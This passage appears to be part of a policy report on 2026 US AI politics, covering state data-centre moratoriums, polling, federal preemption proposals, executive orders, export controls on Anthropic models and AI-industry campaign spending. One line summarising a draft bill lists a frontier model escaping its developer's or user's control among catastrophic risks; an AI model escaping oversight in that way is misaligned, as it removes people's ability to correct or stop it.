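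Sachs replied that saving one project put all of Maine's ratepayers at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. But Mills had a good point about local choice. Supporters of moratoriums often argue that communities should be able to refuse a data centre, and LD 307 would have overruled a community that wanted one. Her claim that the Jay project would not affect other customers is weaker, because it relied on the developers' commitments. The committee's second version would have required the commission to test those commitments.

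On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the 92 it needed, so the veto stood. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed* reported the outcome as a victory for the town. Mills promised to create a study council by executive order. She also signed a separate law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

Under the threshold, a company planning a data centre at the former Loring Air Force Base could have gone ahead only with a smaller project. It had an agreement for 24 MW on top of 2 MW already in the building, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. A developer might also have tried to avoid the threshold by putting up two 19 MW buildings next to each other. The committee's second version would have counted neighbouring buildings with the same owner as one,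 but the version that passed had no such rule.

### New York and Texas

On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a bill to halt data-centre construction for one year, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill covered data centres of 20 MW or more and required regulators to create separate electricity and water rates for them. Governor Hochul did not sign it and instead issued her own order on 14 July. The order made New York the first state to impose a halt, but it was weaker than the bill in most respects.

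The order covers data centres of 50 MW or more, except those used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It applies only to state environmental permits that involve some discretion, and not to applications that officials had already declared complete, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) by the law firm Davis Polk. Towns can still issue their own permits. Hochul's office described a pause of up to one year, but Davis Polk reads the order as lasting until the state finishes an environmental study, however long that takes. The firm also suggested that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW.

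New York had many proposed data centres that a pause could affect. Data centres seeking to connect to its grid had requested nearly 12 gigawatts (GW), of which more than 8 GW had joined the queue in 2025.

The Texas queue was about forty times as long. When Governor Abbott ordered his audit on 3 August, the state's main grid operator had requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90 per cent came from data centres. Developers will not build most of the projects behind these requests, and an audit could show which ones are serious. Abbott asked developers who owned each project, what subsidies they expected, where the power and water would come from and how they would limit noise. Projects that fail to comply will not be connected to the grid.

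Abbott's office said that no data centre would move forward until the audit was complete. But according to Jones Day, the directive itself leaves unclear whether it covers every project in the queue or only the first group due for study, and whether a project that passes must wait for the rest. The directive was therefore something between a paperwork requirement and a moratorium. It was still a notable step for a Republican governor whose state had used tax breaks to attract data centres.

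### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

On 25 March, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data-centre construction. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres on the day it became law, including at half-built sites. It covers any data centre used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also covers any site above 20 MW with equipment typical of AI, either liquid cooling or at least 20 kW of power for a single rack of servers. Connected sites under common control count together towards the 20 MW limit, so a developer could not avoid it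 by splitting a project into smaller buildings.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | 20 MW or more | 1 November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York legislature's bill | 20 MW or more | After one year | Passed, but the governor issued her own order instead |
| New York governor's order | 50 MW or more | After an environmental study | In force |
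| Texas governor's order | Data centres seeking a grid connection | After an audit | In force |
| Sanders bill | AI data centres, including any above 20 MW with AI-type equipment | When Congress passes a law ending it | Not passed |

To end the halt, Congress would have to pass laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure, among other things, that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to make sure that workers benefit from AI, by preventing job losses and sharing AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive a subsidy. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to state that the moratorium is over.

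Some of these conditions, such as the ban on subsidies, are easy to write into law, but others are close to impossible to guarantee. Nobody knows how to prevent all job losses from AI, for example. The bill's wording could therefore stop construction permanently, although one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later law could lift the moratorium without any of the conditions being met. In practice, the bill would freeze construction until Congress agreed on AI rules, whereas companies now keep building while it fails to agree. That would give the industry a strong reason to want an agreement.

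The bill joins local complaints to AI safety, but its opening findings are mostly about AI itself. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and they cite calls by other researchers to pause development or prohibit superintelligence. Only one of the sixteen statements and examples listed concerns a data centre's electricity use. It puts the consumption of Meta's site in Louisiana at three times the yearly consumption of New Orleans. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave more weight to present harms. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she cited surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills, along with the "existential harm" AI poses to society.

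The bill could slow AI development only indirectly, and its effect would depend largely on the meaning of "upgrading", which it does not define. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, the halt would slow frontier development fairly soon, because companies could not keep their existing sites up to date. If it covers only larger buildings or power supplies, companies could continue frontier development for years. The bill also specifies no penalty for a company that keeps building, although the Energy Department could inspect sites and withhold future permits.

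The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS News, 2026). Republicans controlled both. The Democrats' own leaders, Chuck Schumer in the Senate and Hakeem Jeffries in the House, had also not backed a specific proposal on data centres as of July, according to *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026).

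### What the public thought

In the best-known survey, Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults from 2 to 18 March and asked whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported on 13 May that 71 per cent were opposed, 48 per cent of them strongly, and 27 per cent were in favour. By comparison, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

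Strong opponents made up 48 per cent of everyone interviewed, or about two-thirds of all opponents. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, but Democrats were more likely to be strongly opposed (56 per cent) than independents (48 per cent) or Republicans (39 per cent). Opposition was somewhat higher in the Midwest and South, at about 75 per cent, than in the East (68 per cent) and West (63 per cent).

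Gallup asked supporters and opponents for their reasons in a separate web survey in April. Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution or noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, land and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55 per cent mentioned jobs and 13 per cent mentioned tax revenue.

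Candidates mostly talked about data centres as a cause of high bills, but in the March survey opposition was more closely linked to worry about the environment than to worry about the cost and supply of energy. Among people who worried about energy, 73 per cent opposed data centres, compared with 65 per cent of those who did not. For worry about the environment, the figures were 78 and 52 per cent.

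The figure of seven in ten also depends on how the question was asked. Gallup reported no neutral option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey that let people say they neither supported nor opposed local data centres. In February and March, 49 per cent were opposed, compared with 71 per cent in Gallup's poll at about the same time. Many of Gallup's opponents may therefore have had no firm view. By June and July, opposition in Annenberg's survey had risen to 61 per cent and support had fallen from 21 to 14 per cent, which suggests that some people soon formed one. The later survey covered 1,320 people and found majorities opposed among Democrats (69 per cent), Republicans (54) and independents (53).

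Over the same months, Annenberg found no significant change in what people expected from AI or in how many wanted more regulation of it. Frequent users of AI were more hopeful than others about its effect on the country, but just as opposed to a data centre nearby. The growing opposition to data centres therefore does not seem to have come from growing fear of AI, which is a problem for a bill that treats the two as one cause. Neither survey included a question about a moratorium. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre without wanting to stop construction across the state, so the results are better evidence of support for local controls than for a national halt.

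### Arguments for and against a halt

The main argument for a halt is that rules take time to write and data centres last for decades. Once a utility has built a power plant for a data centre, regulators can argue only about who pays for it. Budion (2026), in *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*, reports that Senator Mark Lawrence, a Maine Democrat, wanted the state to "absorb and understand" the effects first. Nicole Grohoski, another Democratic senator, argued that a pause could even help the industry, because residents would go on blocking projects one by one without rules they trusted.

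But legislators can write rules while construction continues. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that creates a separate rate for customers above 20 MW. Virginia, which has far more data centres than Maine, passed bills in 2026 that will require utilities to set rates for customers above 25 MW after the start of 2027. The case for a halt is therefore strongest in places with no rules and a large project on the way. It is also stronger in small towns, which may have only one planner and can need more than a few months to write rules. Marshalltown's council was still arguing over its zoning rules in November, when its four-month pause had almost run out.

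Opponents of a halt mostly point to lost jobs and taxes. Supporters of data centres in Gallup's survey mentioned jobs four times as often as taxes, but a town in Jay's position probably has more to gain from the taxes. The $550 million investment in Jay would create about 100 permanent jobs, or one for every $5.5 million, and most of the construction work would end when the building opened. Property tax would come in every year and could replace much of what the town lost with its mill.

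Property taxes go mainly to the host town, while any increase in electricity rates falls on every customer of the utility. A town can therefore be right to want a data centre that is bad for its state. This is the best argument for deciding at state level, but it supports a test like the one in Maine's rejected exemption process more strongly than a complete halt.

Another objection is that companies will build elsewhere. Matt Harrington, a Republican state senator in Maine, said that they would go to states that get 70 per cent of their power from coal, and that Maine would still receive the pollution. Only a handful of states burn that much coal, but he is right that a halt in one state moves much of the construction to others. A halt may not even protect the state's own ratepayers. Maine shares a wholesale power market with the rest of New England, so a data centre in Connecticut could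 raise prices in Maine. A local halt works much better against noise or water use, which affect the area near the site.

Steven Foster, a Republican in the Maine House, thought the moratorium was unnecessary because nobody was going to build a giant data centre in Maine. If he was right, the state would also have lost little from a halt, apart from the projects in Jay and a few other places.

A national halt would prevent companies from moving between states, but they could still move abroad. House Republicans argued in 2025 that state AI laws would hold the United States back against China, and that argument applies much more strongly to a bill that freezes all American AI construction. The bill's halt does not depend on other countries doing the same, although some of the people it quotes in its favour want reciprocity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if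 he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attached a similar condition to a slowdown.

To influence other countries, the national bill would require the Commerce Department to block sales of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would cover most American allies as well as China. It could slow AI development in countries that depend on American hardware, but it would not stop China from using chips that it makes itself. The objection about China is therefore a serious one for the national bill, though it barely applies to a four-month pause in Iowa.

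Building-trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers, have an interest in avoiding a halt because their members would be the first to lose work. The bill would require data centres built after the moratorium to pay the prevailing wage and use project labour agreements, which fix pay and conditions for a whole site before work starts. Those terms would be little help to an electrician who needs a job this year if Congress takes five years to lift the halt. New York's order partly avoids this problem by letting smaller projects and those with complete applications continue while officials write similar labour terms.

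### Having developers pay for their own power

The White House and the companies proposed instead that construction continue and developers pay for the electricity, as promised in Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026.

The pledge is enforceable only if a utility contract, a tariff approved by a state commission, or a statute includes its terms. AEP Ohio's tariff, for example, binds a data centre whether or not its owner has signed the pledge.

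Several states were trying to make such promises binding. In June Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centres pay "all of their electric infrastructure costs", according to Texas Scorecard's *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs*. He also asked them which of his aims would need new laws, so his directive did not settle the matter. But regulators who can refuse a grid connection can penalise companies in a way the White House cannot. In New York, Hochul asked officials to consider charging data centres in advance for grid improvements and making them pay into an insurance pool to cover equipment left without a customer if a data centre closed early.

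Even a strict contract does not easily cover the higher market prices that a data centre's demand causes. A data centre that brings its own new power plant largely avoids this problem because it adds supply along with demand. The GRID Act, proposed in Congress, would require every data centre to bring its own power or take it from a "captive source", according to Bridges.

Bridges also points out that few of the legislative bills in this area require the power to be renewable. The quickest option for many developers is an on-site gas turbine, which can prevent higher household bills but brings more noise and dirtier air to the neighbours. The companies' offer to pay for power would address the complaint about bills if someone enforced it, but it would not address the effects on water or farmland. Many of the people in Gallup's survey had reasons other than bills for opposing a data centre.

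## January to August 2026: how the parties divided over federal AI rules

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would have halted data centre construction until Congress agreed on rules for AI. Few members backed it, but many wanted rules of some kind. Congress could write one national rulebook that overrides state laws, add federal safety duties on top of state laws, or pass nothing. If it passed nothing, state laws would stay in force and legislatures would add more, so deadlock would not be a victory for the AI companies. Members who wanted light rules therefore needed a bill, while those who liked the state laws could accept deadlock.

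Preemption would first displace three states' laws on developers of frontier AI. The laws in California (in force since January 2026) and New York (effective 1 January 2027) require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July, is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

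| Proposal | Who proposed it | Effect on state laws | Federal duties for AI developers | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Policy Framework (March 2026) | White House | Overrides laws on AI development and some others | Child-safety features, but nothing specific to frontier models | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Overrides laws on the development of AI models | Safety frameworks, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Discussion draft |
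| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Leaves them in place | Federal testing before release | Not passed |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | President Trump | None | None; developers may volunteer models for review | In force |

### The White House proposal

In his December order, Trump had told his advisers to draft a national standard. The White House released the result on 20 March (Steptoe, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, 2026). It was a list of recommendations, so a member of Congress still had to turn it into a bill.

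The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development, on the grounds that it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. They also could not unduly burden someone who uses AI for a purpose that would be legal without it, or penalise a developer when another person breaks the law with its model.

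The first of these limits would remove the state laws on frontier AI, and the framework offers no binding replacement. It calls for Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. It puts no safety duty on the developers and opposes any new federal body to write AI rules. On catastrophic risk, the framework comes close to the 2025 ban on state AI laws, but without the ten-year limit.

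It is more demanding about children and electricity. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages, for example by asking a parent, and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also have to ensure that households do not pay more for electricity because of new data centres. States would keep their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

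The framework also exempts state "laws of general applicability", including those that protect children and consumers. A ban on child sexual abuse material would clearly survive, since it covers photographs as well as AI images. A law written only for chatbots that talk to children might not, because it singles out AI. The framework leaves this question open, which many parents would care about more than anything else in the document.

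Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Brett Guthrie, the three House Republicans with the most control over a federal AI bill, promised to work with Democrats on a national framework, according to E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*. They had little choice, because Senate Republicans were seven votes short of overcoming a filibuster.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led Republican opposition to the 2025 ban, released a draft of her Trump America AI Act two days before the White House released its own proposal. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found that her draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. It would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn had objected in 2025 that Congress was removing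 state protections and offering nothing in return. Her draft suggests that she would accept a national standard if it gave people stronger grounds to sue technology companies, a condition that much of the industry would reject.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal for national AI rules, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Two more House members from each party supported the release. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but neither held a leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A Bipartisan Blockbuster Bill on AI*.

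The draft combines preemption with duties similar to those in the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $50 million the year before, and a "large" one if they had more than $500 million. The draft has sections on transparency, whistleblower protection and audits by licensed independent organisations.

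Its threshold for catastrophic risk is lower than most people would expect. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

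Under the draft, auditors would check whether a developer's precautions are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that promised great advances in medicine could therefore pass with a higher chance of disaster than one that wrote advertisements. Economists would often approach the problem this way, but nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk of a new model. Much would depend on the auditor's judgement and on who pays the auditor.

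Section 121 of the draft deals with state laws on the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its language is broad enough to preempt the three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would replace them with similar federal duties, which the White House framework would not. States would mainly lose the freedom to pass stricter rules later if the federal duties proved too weak and Congress could not agree to strengthen them.

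Supporters of the draft gave different reasons for backing it. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a statement on Obernolte's site, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the US to fall behind China. She also said the draft preserved the ability of "states and parents to protect children". Trahan stressed "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems" and protection for workers. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was more guarded and called the draft "an encouraging first step".

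Trahan's claim about workers is the hardest to support. The workforce part of the draft consists mostly of education programmes, data collection, forecasts and studies. The section closest to a duty on employers concerns disclosures under the federal law requiring notice of mass layoffs, so unions had reason to want more.

The draft soon had opponents in industry, civil society and the labour movement, though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action. The White House was another obstacle, as it had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Obernolte argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that Congress "can't afford to wait".

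Obernolte had also found AI issues on which the parties could agree more easily. In April he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals on issues including technical standards, research and the government's use of AI, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

### Federal duties on top of state laws

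Congress can also set a minimum and let states exceed it, as it does with the minimum wage. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, takes roughly this approach. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release. The bill had not passed by the end of August 2026. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill goes further, with federal approval of AI products among its conditions. Another bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, seeks only to preserve the states' power to regulate AI.

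The usual objection to state AI laws, the cost of following many sets of rules, is stronger for some laws than for others. A small company that sells software for sorting job applications may well struggle with fifty definitions of discrimination. But New York's frontier law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford the legal help they need to comply.

Supporters of preemption have a better argument about who should decide. A developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training also affects customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. That would be a strong reason for Congress to write the rule, but it is a weaker reason to remove California's rule before Congress has written one.

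### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

While Congress discussed drafts, the administration acted on its own. Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

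Trump signed a narrower version of the May draft on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national-security concerns. It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions rule out a mandatory licence. The final order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

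Bernie Sanders complained that Trump's executive order on AI "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government showed that it could do a lot without relying on the order.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its less powerful, publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to keep both from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut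 off both models for everyone.

The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, the same argument the administration had used against state AI laws.

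A group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for working out the details of the voluntary review (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called it "voluntary" in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

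The order gives the government no power to block a release, and the action against Anthropic relied on export law. But a company deciding in August whether to volunteer a model knew what had happened to Anthropic in June, and would probably hesitate to refuse. Within days of the ban, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that often criticises the administration, had called it "chaotic" and suggested it might be a preview of how the government would regulate AI. In one respect the companies were worse off than under a formal licence, which would normally come with published criteria and a right of appeal.

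Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which a framework based on cooperation with American developers was unlikely to reach anyway.

Republicans in Washington mostly opposed strict federal AI rules, yet a Republican administration had taken two of the most capable models off the market for nearly three weeks, without a new law and with little public explanation.

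### Divisions among Republicans

Most Republicans in Congress preferred light rules. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that "the less government is involved in this, the better". Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue", according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. No Republican NOTUS interviewed opposed all regulation, but the party could not agree on what to regulate.

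Child safety caused one of the clearest splits. Some Republicans wanted to make platforms liable for harm to children, while others preferred transparency rules and parental controls, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). They were also divided over how to protect writers and musicians whose work AI companies use for training. The White House wanted to leave that question to the courts, though it said it considered such training legal.

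Hawley spoke for Republicans who worry about workers. Besides his testing bill with Blumenthal, he had joined Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in proposing that large employers report layoffs caused by AI. In 2025, Republican governors had defended states' powers. The White House's exemption for zoning met part of their concern, but it did not help a governor who had signed a law on AI models themselves.

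Data centres divided Republicans in Washington and outside it. In late March, House Republicans resisted a push to speed up data centre construction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). In July a conservative group called Humans First organised protests against data centres. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and its spokesman told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand". Critics called the group a front for the left, and people close to the administration said it had no influence there, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). One disputed group is weak evidence of Republican opinion, but Gallup found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, which suggests that the group had an audience.

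### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats agreed more readily than Republicans that AI needed rules, but argued about how far to take on the industry. In January, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a choice between a populist message about workers, billionaires and data centres and a friendlier one about innovation. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had just set up a commission on AI policy. Advocacy groups complained to him in writing that its leaders, including Lieu and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, had close ties to large technology companies.

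The Sanders bill brought the disagreement into the open. Warner had worked with Hawley on layoffs, but at a summit in March he criticised the bill's proposal to halt data centre construction. Suhas Subramanyam, whose Virginia district includes Loudoun County, where data centres bring in substantial tax revenue, supported the Obernolte–Trahan draft. He said he wanted the country to stay a leader in AI but develop it "in a responsible manner that protects people and communities".

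State Democrats had the same argument, with construction projects at stake. Governor Mills had vetoed Maine's moratorium partly to save a $550 million investment. In New York, state senator Kristen Gonzalez had earlier wanted a three-year halt. In the summer she toured the state to press Governor Hochul to sign the legislature's stricter bill.

Many Democrats in Congress were reluctant to sound hostile to AI. Anusha Mathur, who compiled the NOTUS survey, wrote to every member to check how she had classified them. Anxious press staff called and wrote back to say that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California had warned earlier in the year that AI might lead to "a revolution". His statement to Mathur began with "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to "mixed". She removed a dozen Democrats in all from the critical group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its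 member was very positive about AI, not mixed.

Mathur suggests several reasons, including the industry's political donations and a sincere concern about China. Even Democrats in competitive districts who did not believe in the industry could see the risk that it would target them. But others thought caution was the greater risk, including Greg Landsman of Ohio, who said, "The longer we wait, the more people get hurt."

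### Measuring the distance between the parties

Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members of Congress by June. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in each party took the opposite view.

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard gives a milder picture. It rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on each of five topics: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centres. The ratings are based on members' votes, sponsored bills and public statements, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026).

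The party averages were close on every topic except data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That gap of 1.67 points is about two-fifths of the scale. On national security, which includes competition with China, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, a gap of half a point.

The two surveys differ partly because of whom they count. Mathur left out about half of Congress for lack of material, and members who speak often about AI may well hold stronger views than the rest. She also gave each member a single label and usually counted support for safeguards as criticism of AI. A Democrat who wanted both safety tests and more research money could be "critical" in her survey but near the middle of Newsweek's scale.

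Neither method can rely much on votes, because few votes in Congress had divided members over AI. Even the Senate's vote to remove the ban on state AI laws was 99 to 1. The scores must therefore depend heavily on statements and sponsored bills, which carry less political risk for a member than a vote. The scores are reasonable evidence of what members wanted the public to hear, but weaker evidence of how they would vote on a provision like Section 121.

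Ordinary voters had also begun to divide by party. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a larger share of Democrats than Republicans felt "more concerned than excited" about AI's spread into everyday life. Republicans had been the more worried party in Pew's 2021 survey, and the two were about level in 2025. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Democrats had become more alarmed over the previous few years and Republicans less so.

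The change came while Trump was championing the industry, so some voters may have followed their party's leaders. But fears about jobs were also rising, and Democrats may have reacted more strongly to them. About seven in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up seven points from 2024.

Party loyalty had changed opinion on data centres much less. Republicans in Congress were furthest from Democrats on that subject, yet most Republican voters in Gallup's poll opposed having a data centre nearby. Democrats could therefore hope to win over some Republicans by attacking data centres, and any Republican who defended them had to disagree with many of their own supporters.

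Congress had still not passed a general AI law when the Senate began its last week before the midterms. By then the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), and it also failed.

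## Campaign money from the AI industry and its critics

Congress had not settled on AI rules, so the decision would probably fall to the members elected in November 2026. Two networks of super PACs, one favouring light national rules and the other stricter ones, spent more than $50 million in the primaries to influence who those members would be. Both were financed largely by people who build AI or invest in it.

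### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a $100 million project to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics. The approach looked promising because Congress then passed a law the crypto industry wanted.

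Political strategists Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto run the network. Its Think Big committee backs Democrats, and American Mission backs Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, separate from his gift to MAGA Inc.

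Journalists often linked the network to OpenAI, which says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct this one. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network. The director of Build American AI told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied this.

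The network's main aim was a single national framework for AI, and in 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state laws. By the summer of 2026 it had softened its position and endorsed New York's law on frontier AI, and Build American AI endorsed the one in Illinois. OpenAI had moved in the same direction shortly before, while Andreessen Horowitz had long argued against state AI laws, so the network's largest donors no longer clearly agreed.

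### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson heads its central nonprofit, Public First Action, which works with three super PACs: one also called Public First, which is bipartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Public First Action wants more disclosure from frontier developers about their models, tighter controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards than the states have.

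The two networks were closer on policy than their spending suggests. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposed state laws. Both groups also wanted to protect children online.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. When it announced the second donation, Anthropic (2026) said both were exclusively for public education and policy work. Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

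Anthropic (2026) did not mention that condition in its February announcement, and many news organisations assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. The company disclosed the condition in April, after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

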